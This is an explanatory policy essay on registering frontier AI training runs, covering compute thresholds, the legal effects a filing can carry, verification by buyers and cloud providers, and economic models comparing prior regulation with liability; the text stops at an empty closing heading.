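# Registration of frontier AI training runs as a condition of lawful deployment or as evidence of compliance

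## What can be registered, and what registration can do in law

Registration of frontier AI means giving a public authority required information to keep on record about a frontier model, or about the company, computation or machines behind it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. Few companies can build one, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts.

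A government setting up a register has to decide what a filing does in law. It can make registration a condition, so that a company breaks the law if it trains or releases a model without filing. Or it can use the register as evidence of whether a company met its other duties, with training and release lawful whether or not the company filed. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), effective on 1 January 2027, makes registration a condition for large developers. The European Union requires providers to notify the European Commission of their largest models and can fine those that fail to. Several other arrangements are possible between these.

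### Training runs and compute thresholds

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters until it performs well. Developers usually start with small experiments, then do one large pre-training run to build the model's general abilities, then refine the model with further training, called fine-tuning. In this debate, "training run" nearly always means the large pre-training run.

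Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. It is a quantity, not a speed, and a developer can calculate it from its hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) multiply the number of chips (N), the seconds they run (L), their peak speed (H) and the share of that speed they reach on average (U):

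C = N × L × H × U

A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak of 989 trillion operations a second, performs about 5 × 10^19 operations a second, or 3 × 10^26 in 70 days. For the common kind of language model, the guidelines also offer a shortcut, which is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens also requires 3 × 10^26 operations by this method.

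Laws use this number as a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to anything above it. The case for using compute comes mainly from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but not the model's abilities or number of users. A cloud company can check it without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost, so small firms stay out of scope. Heim and Koessler put the computing for a 10^25 run at about $7 million and for a 10^26 run at about $70 million. Compute does not track danger well. More compute tends to lower a model's error, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but each link is loose. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude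 proxy" for risk and would use it only as a first filter, with safety requirements based on tests of the model itself.

The two thresholds that recur in legislation, 10^25 and 10^26, reflect where the frontier stood when officials chose them. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, set 10^26 for its reporting rules, above any model then known. The EU's AI Act set 10^25, which some existing models, probably including GPT-4, already exceeded. A list from about mid-2025 by the research group Epoch AI has 33 models at or above 10^25, including xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. A register that uses the lower threshold will therefore soon include many models far from the frontier.

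Researchers and lawmakers also disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% and developers repeat it too often to re-measure each time. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill rewriting the RAISE Act, adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to the total. The Commission also adds the compute a developer spends generating private synthetic data, but leaves out model evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. The parent-model exclusion matters because Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the compute for a new one by up to ten times, which is the full gap between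 the two thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that computation after training can have a similar effect: an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons at length. A register that relies on training compute will therefore miss some capable models, whatever its legal effect.

### Training, internal use and deployment

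Starting a large training run and releasing the finished model are separate decisions, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats each as a point at which a company can decide not to proceed. Developers often use a model internally for a long time before release, with access limited to their own staff and systems. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did, and that Anthropic put snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to provisional internal use during late-stage training. Some models may never be released outside the company.

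Internal use of a model is not obviously safer than public deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more permissions, such as the ability to run code on company servers or launch further training runs. Internal use also does not produce the user reports and press coverage from which an authority might learn that the model exists.

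So what a statute covers depends heavily on its choice of verb. In the New York bill, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, and lending it to an outside evaluator does not count. A law that attached conditions only to deployment in that sense would not have applied during the six months before GPT-4's release, but one that also covered "developing" or "operating" a model would have.

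### Four objects and three moments

A law can require several things to be registered. The first is the developer, including its names, addresses, owners and contact persons, as in New York's disclosure statement. An authority then knows whom to contact but, as Kwon and Casper observe, not what systems the company is using internally. The second is the training run. Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about ongoing or planned work on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The third is the finished model, with its actual compute and test results.

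The fourth is the computing cluster, the building or group of buildings whose linked chips carry out a run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the executive order's threshold for clusters as 10^20 operations a second with networking above 100 gigabits a second. (The 100,000 chips in the example above have a combined peak of 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second and would have fallen just below this threshold.) Clusters are attractive to register because they are hard to hide, but registering one reveals little about the runs inside it. According to Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's run took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold. An authority with that building on its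 register would not know which of some twenty possible runs of this size had taken place.

A law that registers runs or models also has to set when developers file. Before training, a developer has only a plan and an estimate of the compute it will use. The Commission expects providers to make that estimate before the large run begins, since they have to reserve the chips anyway, and accepts an error of 30%. Only a filing at this stage comes early enough for an authority to prevent the model from being created. A filing after training can report the actual compute and early test results, but by then someone can steal the model and staff can start using it. A filing just before release can be the most complete, but it comes after any internal use. Developers and clusters have no such life cycle, so a law that registers them needs a renewal date instead.

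### Five legal effects

None of this settles what follows if a developer does not file. The possible effects form a rough scale.

1. *Reporting duty.* The developer must file and faces a penalty if it does not. Training and release remain lawful.
2. *Evidentiary registration.* A filing counts as proof, or creates a presumption, that the developer met certain legal requirements. It does not decide whether the developer may go ahead.
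3. *Precondition satisfied by filing alone.* Training, release or operation is unlawful without a current registration, but anyone who submits the required information has one. The authority does not judge the model.
4. *Notice and wait.* Filing starts a fixed period. When it ends the developer may go ahead, unless the authority has objected.
5. *Licence.* The developer may go ahead only after the authority has judged the application against a standard and granted permission.

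The scale is rough because evidentiary registration is hard to place on it. In its pure form, filing is voluntary, which makes it milder than a reporting duty, but the presumption can greatly help a company facing a lawsuit. Existing AI laws attach similar presumptions to things other than registration. In the EU, as Heim and Koessler explain, a provider that follows an approved code of practice gets a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, but may prove compliance another way. The New York bill deems a developer compliant with one of its publication duties if the required facts are in a larger document.

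Notice and wait differs from a licence mainly in what happens when officials do nothing. An understaffed office lets models through under notice and wait but blocks them under a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a licensing scheme that would authorise only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems.

A law can combine several legal effects. For example, it might require developers to register as a condition of operating, report each run or face a fine, and wait 30 days before release. It can also vary the effect with the size of the run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name figures. One would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and regulate it from 10^22. Two others would prohibit it at 10^27 and begin licensing or monitoring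 at 10^25. The fourth would ban training outright at 10^25, so one can infer little about a law's severity from its threshold alone.

Where operating without a current registration is unlawful, an authority can stop a model by withdrawing its registration, but only if the statute grants the power to withdraw. If the statute grants only a power to fine, a developer with a valid filing keeps it however alarming its model turns out to be. New York's bill, for example, imposes fines for missing or false disclosure statements but does not provide for suspension. A power to act against a model can also exist separately from registration. Under a separate article of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to recall a model from the market whether or not the model is registered.

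### One release under five rules

Suppose a country sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and requires developers to file details of each model that exceeds it before release. A developer completes the 70-day run of 3 × 10^26 operations described above, files nothing, and offers the model to the public as a paid online service. No one has been harmed so far.

| Legal effect | What is unlawful | Who can act | What they must prove | Can the model stay on the market? |
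|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | The failure to file | The authority or public lawyer that the statute names | The run passed the threshold and no filing arrived in time | Yes |
| Evidentiary registration | Nothing, as far as filing goes | Whoever enforces the developer's other duties | A breach of one of those duties, with no presumption in the developer's favour | Yes, unless that breach itself justifies an order against the model |
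| Precondition satisfied by filing alone | The release, and continued operation if the statute covers it | The authority; a court, if the statute allows an order to stop | The run passed the threshold, the release took place, and there was no current registration | Not lawfully, until the developer files |
| Notice and wait | Release before the period has run | As above | As above, except that the missing element is a completed waiting period | Not lawfully, until the developer has filed and the period has passed without objection |
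| Licence | Release without permission | As above, often with criminal prosecutors | As above, except that the missing element is a licence | Not lawfully, until the authority grants one, which it may refuse to do |

Under the rules in the last three rows, the authority does not have to show that the model is dangerous or that the developer was careless. It still has to show that the run passed 10^26, which may be the hardest part when there is no filing on record. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's test scores. Its check of the method found an average error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval reaching to a factor of 5. For the invented model, an underestimate by a factor of 2.2 would still give about 1.4 × 10^26, but an underestimate by a factor of 5 would give 6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, and the case would fail. Whichever rule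 it is enforcing, an authority without a filing needs the power to demand records from the developer or its cloud provider.

Even when deployment is unlawful, a rich developer can pay the penalty and keep operating unless the statute lets someone order the service to close. Under the third rule, the developer can make its deployment lawful in an afternoon by filling in the form, though it remains liable for the days before. If it had published the model's parameters for download instead of running a service, an order against it would not recover the copies.

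If the law had required the filing before training, the breach would have begun about ten weeks or more earlier. Under the last three rules, the training run itself would then have been unlawful, but the release would not necessarily have been. A statute that forbids unregistered training needs a clause on what a developer may do with the resulting model, or the ban stops having any effect when the run ends.

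A developer might instead file on time but describe safety tests that it never ran. Under a reporting duty, the false statement is the breach, and the model stays deployed. Under evidentiary registration, the developer is better off than if it had not filed, at least for a while, because it has a presumption of compliance until someone produces evidence to rebut it.

Where filing alone satisfies the precondition, the effect of a false filing depends on the statute's wording. If the statute requires only a current filing, the release is lawful and the lie is a separate offence with its own penalty. If it requires a true and complete filing, the release was unlawful from the first day, although nobody outside the company could have known. Under notice and wait, an authority that let the period expire because it relied on invented tests has lost its chance to object, unless the statute says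 that a false filing never started the waiting period or allows the authority to reopen the matter. A licence obtained by deceit will generally remain valid, and the model's release lawful, until the authority revokes the licence, which it also needs the power to do.

The same officials can act against a missing form or a false one, but they need different evidence for each. They can easily tell from the register that a form is missing, but to prove that one is false they need to know what happened inside the company, and often what its managers knew. Even the compute figure is hard to check because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no regime has an independent technical means of verifying it. A wrong figure also does not always make the form false. Under the Commission's 30% tolerance, a developer that reported this run in good faith as 2.4 × 10^26 would have filed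 correctly.

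## The arguments for and against making registration a precondition

Most arguments for a precondition start from how little governments know. When *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) appeared, four months after the release of GPT-4, officials knew only what AI companies had chosen to tell them, and each company could only guess what its rivals were building. The paper proposed that each country open a register for models slightly beyond GPT-4. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities in confidence, but would not hand over the model or the data files. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful, and a developer that filed deceptively would at the least lose its registration.

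*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes registration without requiring models to pass any test. A developer would report which safety tests it had run and what it knew about the model's risks, but the law would not specify which tests to run. Hadfield would set the threshold at the point beyond which the government lacks knowledge about models, rather than the point at which they become dangerous. On this view, a register is worth having even if every frontier model turns out to be harmless, because officials need the information to find that out.

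A plain reporting duty would get the same information from any company willing to give it. Hadfield and colleagues expect honest companies to register and want investigators to look harder at the rest, and a reporting duty would do much of this sorting too. A precondition also lets customers refuse a model because it is unregistered, and lets officials halt a model by suspending its registration. Much of the argument is about whether these two additions are worth the trouble they bring.

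### How buyers would check

Some employers face penalties for hiring people without checking that they may work in the country, and some banks face penalties for opening accounts for companies that do not officially exist. Hadfield wants commercial buyers of AI to have a similar duty. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024), a report Hadfield co-wrote, contains most of the details.

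Suppose a bank wants to run its customer service on a new frontier model. The developer has already filed, and the authority has given the model a unique identifier and the developer a digital certificate. The filing is secret, but a public search page shows whether the model is registered. The bank looks up the identifier before it signs. It will probably also ask the developer to guarantee the registration in the contract, so that it can recover its losses if the guarantee proves false. If the bank skips the check and the model turns out to be unregistered, the bank owes a fine, which for a large organisation could be a substantial percentage of annual turnover. A model below the threshold has no entry, so its developer has to show the bank that the model did not need to be registered.

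Making registration a precondition appeals to governments because it requires few inspectors. Banks, phone makers and software companies already have compliance departments, and a developer shut out of the corporate market may well lose more than a fine would cost it. McKernon and colleagues treat loss of the market as the main penalty and fines on the developer as the second. They do not want officials to pursue members of the public, although the 2023 proposal also made it unlawful for individuals to use an unregistered model. They also suggest giving buyers six to twelve months to learn the rules.

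The bank's check shows only that a filing exists under a model's name, and the filing could be false. The model could also change after the check. Hadfield points out, in discussing outside tests of models, that someone who uses a model over the internet cannot easily tell whether the developer has since modified it or which model a given prompt went to. A bank that looked up one model in January may therefore be using a different one by June.

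### Suspension as an off-switch

If businesses may use only models with a valid registration, an authority can quickly stop the use of a model by suspending its registration. In Hadfield's example, one developer reports a dangerous capability that other developers have not yet tested for. Officials could suspend the registrations of the models in question while their developers investigated.

How fast a suspension takes effect depends on how often customers check the register. If the bank checks only when it signs a contract, a later suspension prevents new contracts but leaves the bank's own service running. If the bank's software checks once a day, the service can run for up to a day after the order. Hadfield raises the possibility of checking at each API call, meaning every time a customer's software sends the model a request. To allow this, each answer could carry the model's identifier,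 which the customer's software would look up on the register before using the answer. A suspension could then take effect within seconds.

That speed would make every service built on a frontier model depend on the register, and an outage at the register would either stop all of them or force them to run without checking it. Certificates that expire after an hour would be a compromise. The customer's software would need a new one only once an hour, but a suspension would take up to an hour to take effect.

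The power to suspend also creates a legal difficulty, because suspension needs a standard even though registration on these terms does not. An authority that can suspend a model when "significant enough risks" appear has to decide how much risk is enough, which means judging safety after release instead of before. A legislature could write the ground for suspension into the statute, as US law does for food facilities. Otherwise officials would have the discretion that the filing stage was designed to avoid.

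### Proposals that want a judgement before release

McKernon and colleagues want developers to register models before deployment, but they reject licensing and mandatory standards because they thought in 2024 that AI safety tests were too immature to enforce. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues, describes a stricter scheme, in which a developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and would keep it only while meeting a set of safety standards. The paper also makes a case for licensing development, because a model can be stolen or used internally before release. A development licence might require protection against theft, a log of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. Smith, in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), shares the worry about theft and describes a middle course, in which a company would need a licence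 only to deploy a model but could not get one unless it had trained the model safely and securely.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an approval scheme modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs. Before training, the developer applies for an authorisation that records the model's details, a timetable and estimates of how its abilities will grow, and the regulator verifies the agreed security measures. During training, the regulator sets the requirements the model must meet before release, and the developer plans a set of experiments for each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model meets the requirements, the regulator issues a deployment card that states the conditions of lawful use.

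Neither camp thinks that the safety tests were ready. Anderljung and colleagues would license only the highest-risk activities, and thought in 2023 that a licence might be too burdensome for the models of the time, given the danger they posed. Salvador says the main obstacles include writing a complete list of requirements and designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. The camps disagree about who should bear the consequences of not having adequate tests. Under Salvador's scheme, a regulator could refuse a model whose developer could not show that it was safe, whereas a regulator keeping a register with no standard to pass would have to accept a truthful filing from a developer that had not tested its model at all.

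### Whether a filing rule becomes a licence

Opponents worry that the modest version will turn into the demanding one, and supporters' own writing gives them some grounds for this. Hadfield and colleagues called registration a foundational step towards licensing, should lawmakers later want it. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, yet their list of possible later uses includes licensing, audits of particular companies and compulsory on-off switches. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* welcomes the whole progression, in which companies first notify the government of planned runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval for each run. Meanwhile, sharing test results grows into an official decision on release. Belfield expects the existing structures to "generate their own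 internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes".

If filing rules do tend to grow into licences, a government cannot avoid this just by choosing a reporting duty over a precondition, because the progression starts with notification of the kind Executive Order 14110 required, which was a reporting duty.

US drug law shows how such growth can happen. According to *Certified Safe*, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937, after the manufacturer had tested only its flavour, appearance and smell. A 1938 law required evidence of safety and gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to block a new drug. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962 and required trials of effectiveness. Both expansions followed a disaster and needed a new statute. This history is a weak argument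 against a register, because a comparable AI disaster would probably bring licensing with or without one, though opponents of licensing can fairly read it as a warning.

The worry that registration could become licensing without a new statute is better founded. If officials can reject a filing as incomplete, they can keep asking for more tests until the developer complies or gives up, which makes registration a licence in practice. Hadfield wants disclosure to be "reasonably comprehensive" and would penalise incomplete filings, which leaves some room for this. A legislature can remove most of that room by making registration take effect on submission and having officials pursue defects afterwards. It can also state expressly that the law does not authorise licensing. According to the Hoover Institution, a June 2026 executive order on voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators forbids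 interpreting it as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance.

### What people make of a filing

A register may also falsely reassure customers. McKernon and colleagues suggest a logo or verifiable "stamp of approval" that developers could show in their products and advertising, although the authority would not have approved the model. Customers who see it may reasonably assume that the government has examined the model. A fairly easy fix is for the mark to say only "registered" and for the law to forbid developers to present registration as endorsement, as US rules do for makers of medical devices.

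Officials are harder to protect. If a model causes harm and its developer had described the danger in its filing, people will ask why the office did nothing. The office then has a reason to start reviewing every filing carefully. The mistaken belief that registration means official approval could therefore help turn registration into an actual approval process.

The office may not be able to carry out such reviews. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria, which could take years to set up, and that many of the same concerns apply to registration. Smith likewise found that machine learning expertise was concentrated in industry and universities and lacking in the federal government. The US government has struggled even to list its own uses of AI. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish inventories,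 but at most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so, and Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial scanning of travellers.

Hadfield sees running a register as the way for a government to acquire the missing expertise. This is plausible because a small office can read the number of filings expected. Under the twice-yearly confirmation that McKernon and colleagues propose, developers would make about 600 filings a year even if there are 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, the top of the forecast range. They would make fewer if they could file for a whole family of models together.

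To check a filing's claims about safety tests, officials may need an audit or access to the model. Even an unchecked filing gives each model an official identity, so officials who receive an accident report know which model and company it concerns. But a reporting duty would provide that too. If officials will only store filings, it is hard to justify making it unlawful to release a model without one.

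### What a register would miss

A foreign developer may have no office or assets within a regulator's reach. Buyer verification deals with this fairly well, because the bank in the example is in the regulator's country and pays the fine wherever the developer is. It does little about people who use a foreign chatbot for themselves.

Registration works less well for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of an open-weight model that it downloads for internal use. The question seemed remote to Hadfield because the open-weight models of the time were considerably smaller than GPT-4, but the best of them are now only some months behind the leading closed models. A duty to check would still discourage large companies from using unregistered open-weight models. However, a downloaded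 copy can run without contacting its developer, so a suspension works only on users who choose to obey it. The registration requirement is therefore best enforced before the developer publishes the model.

Some capable models fall below the threshold because their developers reused older models or rely on more computation at the time of use. Some developers may aim to stay just under it, as Nvidia did when it designed slower chips to fall outside US export controls. McKernon and colleagues would use separate criteria for compute, parameters and training data, and they want caution about smaller models built for high-risk fields such as biotechnology. Hadfield expects the threshold to change as officials learn more about what smaller models can do. That expectation is only partly convincing, since officials cannot learn much from a register about models that developers do not have to put on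 it.

A margin for honest error in compute estimates, like the Commission's 30%, also matters more when registration is a precondition. If a developer near the threshold underestimates its compute and does not file, its release is unlawful, and its customers may have broken the law by using the model.

### When a developer files late

Suppose a developer has to confirm its entry by 30 June and an employee forgets. Missing the deadline doesn't make the model more dangerous. Under a reporting duty, the company pays a late fee. Under a strict precondition, its service becomes unlawful, and so does its use by every hospital, bank and software company that relies on it. If those customers' systems check the register at each request, regulators can suspend a model effectively, but a clerical mistake can also make all those systems stop at once.

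A legislature can avoid shutting down a hospital's software over a late form by treating late filing differently from danger. An overdue entry could remain valid for some weeks after a warning while the developer paid a fixed daily fine, one of the penalties that McKernon and colleagues propose for non-compliance. The status that customers see would change only after a formal order or a long refusal to file. Some developers would file less promptly, but that seems a minor drawback by comparison.

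### Checking before the training run

Buyer verification takes effect only when a model reaches customers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose earlier checks by the companies that provide computing power. These companies would keep records of large customers, verify what those customers say about their work and, in some cases, refuse to serve any that lack a required licence. They could ask for proof of registration in the same way.

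The provider would first confirm who the customer was and ask what the chips were for. If the customer declared a training run above the threshold, the provider would look for that run on the register and refuse the job if it found no entry. It would then compare the declaration with what the machines were doing. Much of the information it needs is in its billing records. A customer that rents 10,000 H100 chips for 70 days can perform at most about 6 × 10^25 operations at the chips' peak speed, so the provider can rule out a run of 10^26 on those chips without seeing any code or data. A customer with 100,000 chips could exceed 10^26, so the provider would need technical data on how the hardware was running to judge whether the customer was training a model or serving one.

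A developer might try to hide a run by splitting it among several providers. If a 70-day run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips were divided equally among four providers in turn, each would see 17.5 days of work and 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below a threshold of 10^26. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to watch the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer computing at this rate would cross the threshold in under 24 days, which is reason enough to ask questions. They compare such evasion to "structuring" in banking, where criminals break a large payment into small ones to avoid automatic reports, and they expect evasion to increase as frontier models become more valuable.

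Providers cannot verify most of a developer's filing, such as which data it used or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. Security features in some newer chips may eventually let a developer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that these techniques still needed validation in commercial use.

Unlike a check at release, a check by the compute provider can stop a model from being trained. That matters most where buyer verification is weak, as with models that a company will use only internally, that someone might steal before release, or whose parameters the developer plans to publish. The provider's check also covers foreign companies that rent domestic chips. However, a domestic provider cannot see a run in a foreign data centre, while a domestic buyer can still refuse the finished model. Even together,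 the two checks would leave gaps, and Heim and colleagues think their scheme depends on several countries adopting it, since developers could otherwise move their work to places with laxer rules.

The idea is weakest where the developer owns the chips. Some leading AI companies run their own data centres, so the provider consulting the register would be checking on itself. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to in-house computing as well, but the effectiveness of a developer's duty to refuse itself service would depend on inspection. Smith describes a system that would also license data centres. Microsoft would need approval for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model in them and another to deploy it. Belfield would make access to the latest chips conditional on taking part in regulation, so a company that refused could not assemble a cluster large enough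 for a frontier run.

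## What economic models say about prior conditions and later penalties

A duty to register works only if developers would rather file than not. Economists usually treat this as a comparison of costs. In the version given in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company complies if

k < ρ(F + L)

Here k is the cost of complying, ρ is the probability that the authority detects a breach, F is the fine, and L is whatever else the company loses if the breach is detected. For a register, k includes staff and lawyers' time and the commercial value of any secrets that might leak from the filing. L could be lost customers, or sales that the law no longer allows.

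### A daily fine and a closed service

Suppose it costs a developer $2 million to register a frontier model, and officials have a 30% chance of discovering an unregistered one within a year. The fine is $10,000 a day. If officials catch the developer after a year, it owes $3.65 million, so the expected cost of not registering is about $1.1 million. That is less than the cost of registering, so the developer doesn't register. The result is the same whether the model earns $10,000 a day or $10 million.

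If officials instead close the service for 30 days, the developer of a model that earns $10 million a day loses $300 million. The expected loss is $90 million, or 45 times the cost of filing, so the developer files. The developer of a model that earns $10,000 a day loses only $300,000. Its expected loss is $90,000, so it still does not file. Losing the right to sell is therefore the greatest threat to the companies a frontier register is meant for, but for a minor product it can be a weaker threat than a modest daily fine.

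The threat of closure deters late filing only if the closure lasts. Where filing alone satisfies the precondition, the developer can end the breach as soon as it files. If the service reopens after one day, the expected loss is $3 million, a little more than the cost of filing. If it reopens after two hours, the expected loss is $250,000, and the developer does better by waiting to file until officials notice. So the legislature needs to set a minimum closure period or penalize the days already spent unregistered, unless buyers stay away after the service reopens.

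It could also make the sanction scale without shutting anything down. A fine of 2% of a year's profit would be $73 million for the larger model, an expected cost of about $22 million. A precondition therefore deters better than a reporting duty with a fixed fine, but not necessarily better than one with a fine tied to the company's size.

Raising the probability of detection, ρ, is often more effective than raising the fine, F, because ρ multiplies both F and L, while a higher fine increases only F. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether AI companies remove people's data from trained models on request, also finds that fines above a certain level add little compliance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* shows how inspection determines ρ with an example: an auditor who examines 8 of a company's 20 controls, and spots a fault in an examined control 80%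 of the time, has a 32% chance (0.8 × 8/20) of catching any given fault. Over three yearly audits, the chance rises to 69%. An authority that inspected 8 of 20 large data centres a year with the same skill would have the same chance of finding an unregistered run.

If a well-known company publicly releases a model without registering its training run, detection is nearly certain, because anyone can see that the model exists and has no registry entry. The remaining doubt is whether the run passed the registration threshold. A model used only internally is much harder to detect, and its developer has no sales to lose, so making registration a condition of sale gives the developer almost no reason to register.

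### Shavell's four considerations

One way to control a risk is to set a rule that applies before any harm occurs, and the other is to make whoever causes harm pay for it afterward. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations that bear on the choice: whether officials or companies know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm they do, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

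Companies usually know more about their own products than officials do. This is an argument for liability over safety standards, because a company that expects to pay for harm will act on what it knows, while a regulator may set a standard that is too strict or too lax. The argument hardly applies to a condition that only requires companies to register training runs, because registration sets no safety standard.

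Liability deters less when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, which Shavell (1986) called the judgment-proof problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout was more doubtful about smaller start-ups, whose main assets in mid-2025 were ideas and employees who could leave. A catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion, and Trout expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Registration doesn't increase the damages a developer could pay. It allows a penalty before any harm occurs, but the penalty is for failing to file rather than for carelessness.

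A developer may also avoid being sued because the harm falls on many people, appears years later or is hard to trace to one model. Salvador argues in *Certified Safe* that AI harms are too unpredictable for liability to make developers bear the full risk. Registration complements liability in this respect, because an official record of who released a model and what they knew about it makes a lawsuit easier to bring.

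Liability has an administrative cost advantage over regulation because courts need to act only after something has gone wrong, whereas officials ordinarily check compliance whether or not harm has occurred. Shavell (2012) returned to this difference in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. For a register, the cost of checking stays small as long as officials read the filings without verifying them.

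A bare filing condition avoids the usual objections to prior regulation because it requires very little. For the same reason, it controls access to the market but does little directly about safety. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using both is generally better for society. Regulators lack perfect information, and lawsuits deter companies less when the companies may escape them or be unable to pay.

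### Approval, withdrawal and liability when everyone is learning

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) adds testing to the comparison. In its model, a product is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. Before release, the company pays for tests. Everyone sees the results, which raise or lower the probability that the product is good. If the probability falls low enough, the company gives up, and if it rises high enough, the product goes on sale. Evidence then keeps arriving at no direct cost, but a bad product harms the public while it is on sale. If the evidence becomes bad enough, the product comes off the market.

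The company's interests differ from society's. Suppose a good product is worth 10 a month to society, of which the company collects 4 and other people gain 6. A bad product leaves society 30 a month worse off overall, but the company still collects its 4. If there were nothing more to learn, society would want the product on sale only when it was more than 75% likely to be good, while the company would want it on sale at any probability. Without regulation, the company would skip the tests, release the product at once and never withdraw it.

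In this model, liability is a charge for each month that a bad product is on sale. If the company collected the whole benefit of a good product, full liability would be enough, because the company would face the same gains and losses as society. In the example, it collects only 4 of the benefit of 10. Full liability would be a charge of 34 a month, which leaves the company bearing all of society's loss of 30. Because it bears the whole loss but collects only part of the benefit, the company gives up on testing too early, releases too late and withdraws too early.

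No single charge would lead the company to test the right amount, release at the right time and withdraw at the right time. With a charge of 16, it would lose 12 a month on a bad product, which is 40% of society's loss. It also receives 40% of the gain, so it withdraws at the right time. But it pays the whole cost of testing and gets only 40% of the benefit, so it tests too little and releases too early.

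Officials could instead have the power to order a withdrawal. If they order it when a company facing liability would have withdrawn the product, the public is equally protected from then on, but the company keeps what it earned. The company is therefore willing to test for longer before giving up. Under authorisation, officials decide both when the product may go on sale and when it must be withdrawn.

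Henry and colleagues find that the best combination depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If none does, liability alone is enough. If a modest share does, officials should set the approval and withdrawal standards at the levels best for society and use some liability to discourage the company from testing hopeless products. If the share is large, officials should drop liability and make both standards lenient so that the company keeps testing. Henry and colleagues see roughly this pattern in practice, with liability important for ordinary products, a mixture for aircraft, and approval dominant for medicines.

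Frontier AI probably brings large benefits to people other than its developers, but that alone does not justify lenient approval and no liability. In the main version of the economic model, damage builds up month by month and stops when the product is withdrawn. With frontier AI, withdrawal does not stop the damage if the developer has published the AI model's parameters, and much of the damage may come from a single event. The harder a release is to undo, the less a later power to withdraw it is worth. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study the case where undoing an activity is costly, including when a regulator should commit never to reopen its decision.

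Henry and colleagues assume in their model that everyone sees the test results. They consider this reasonable for drugs, whose makers have to reveal clinical trials. Registration is closer to this assumption than to any of the model's three instruments, because full and honest filings would be one way to let officials, though perhaps not the public, see the results of AI tests.

### Economic models of AI rules

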